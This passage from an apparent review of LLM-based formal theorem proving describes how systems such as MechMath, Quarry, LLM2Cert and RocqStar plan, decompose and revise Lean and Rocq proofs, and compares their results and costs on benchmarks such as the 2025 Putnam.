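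Recognizing a suitable strategy is easier than carrying it out. Yuan and colleagues asked models to choose the most useful theorem or method for a problem from several options. For a problem about the expected time until a random walk reaches either of two boundaries, the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem. GPT-5.4 chose correctly for 82.88% of the problems but proved only 10.62% in Lean. Choosing a method from a list is much easier than thinking of one, so this gap does not show that the model's proofs usually had good plans.

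Adding the correct choice to the prompt as a hint improved the results of two general-purpose DeepSeek models, which suggests that a strategy can be useful even when the model has to work out the details. But the hint substantially worsened the results of two specialized Goedel provers, which may depend more on familiar patterns in Lean than on advice in English.

### Breaking the problem down again

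Some tools divide a failed proof into smaller problems and make a new plan for each. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) introduced such a method for Lean. A model first writes a proof in ordinary language, which is revised until it passes three separate checks by a model or reaches a limit on revisions. A model then translates the proof into Lean and tries to correct any errors.

If errors remain after several rounds, MechMath replaces the failed parts with "sorry", as APOLLO does. It starts with the innermost error and checks the whole proof again after each change, because one mistake can cause many false errors later in the proof. Each gap becomes a separate problem with only the assumptions it needs, and MechMath starts again on it with a new proof in ordinary language.

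MechMath proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model alone proved none in 32 attempts per problem. MechMath's successful proofs took an average of 114 minutes and cost an average of $18.50. Numina, another system in the comparison, proved all 12, averaging 165 minutes and $72.70 on the 11 that MechMath also proved.

The hardest problem, which MechMath could not prove, took Numina 34 hours and cost $1,000. MechMath was cheaper on the problems it could prove. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not show how much MechMath gained from keeping the working parts of a proof.

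Keeping those parts can also preserve a bad plan. Qiu and colleagues note that a flawed approach can produce false subproblems, which may send the system into endless loops. MechMath uses a model to check each subproblem for obvious counterexamples and missing assumptions. If a subproblem keeps producing a copy of itself, the system retries a limited number of times and then gives up on the whole theorem. It makes new plans for the subproblems, but this procedure has no step for replacing the original plan.

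Quarry has a similar weakness. It can consider several plans at the start, but if they fail, it cannot use those failures to propose a different kind of plan. It also gains little on proofs that are one long chain of rewriting, because they have no natural place to divide.

Other systems do change the plan. When LLM2Cert finds a counterexample to one of its formulas, or cannot finish the required proofs, it returns the results to the model and asks for a new formula. In RocqStar, a Rocq system described by Lu and colleagues, one model carries out a plan. After repeated failures, another model analyses the problem and a third revises the plan.

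General coding agents can also abandon an approach that isn't working. In the MathAdv tests, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, could search Lean's library and look for another way to express a problem. It proved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove without these tools. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's chained together three or more intermediate results. The agents therefore seem better at proving things directly from existing results than at developing long new arguments.

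Trying new plans can take a lot of compute, since each one may lead to many more failed attempts. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* describes a controller that uses earlier failures to choose the next action. Such a controller has to determine whether a plan needs more work or should be abandoned, and a list of failed tactics may not be enough information to do so.
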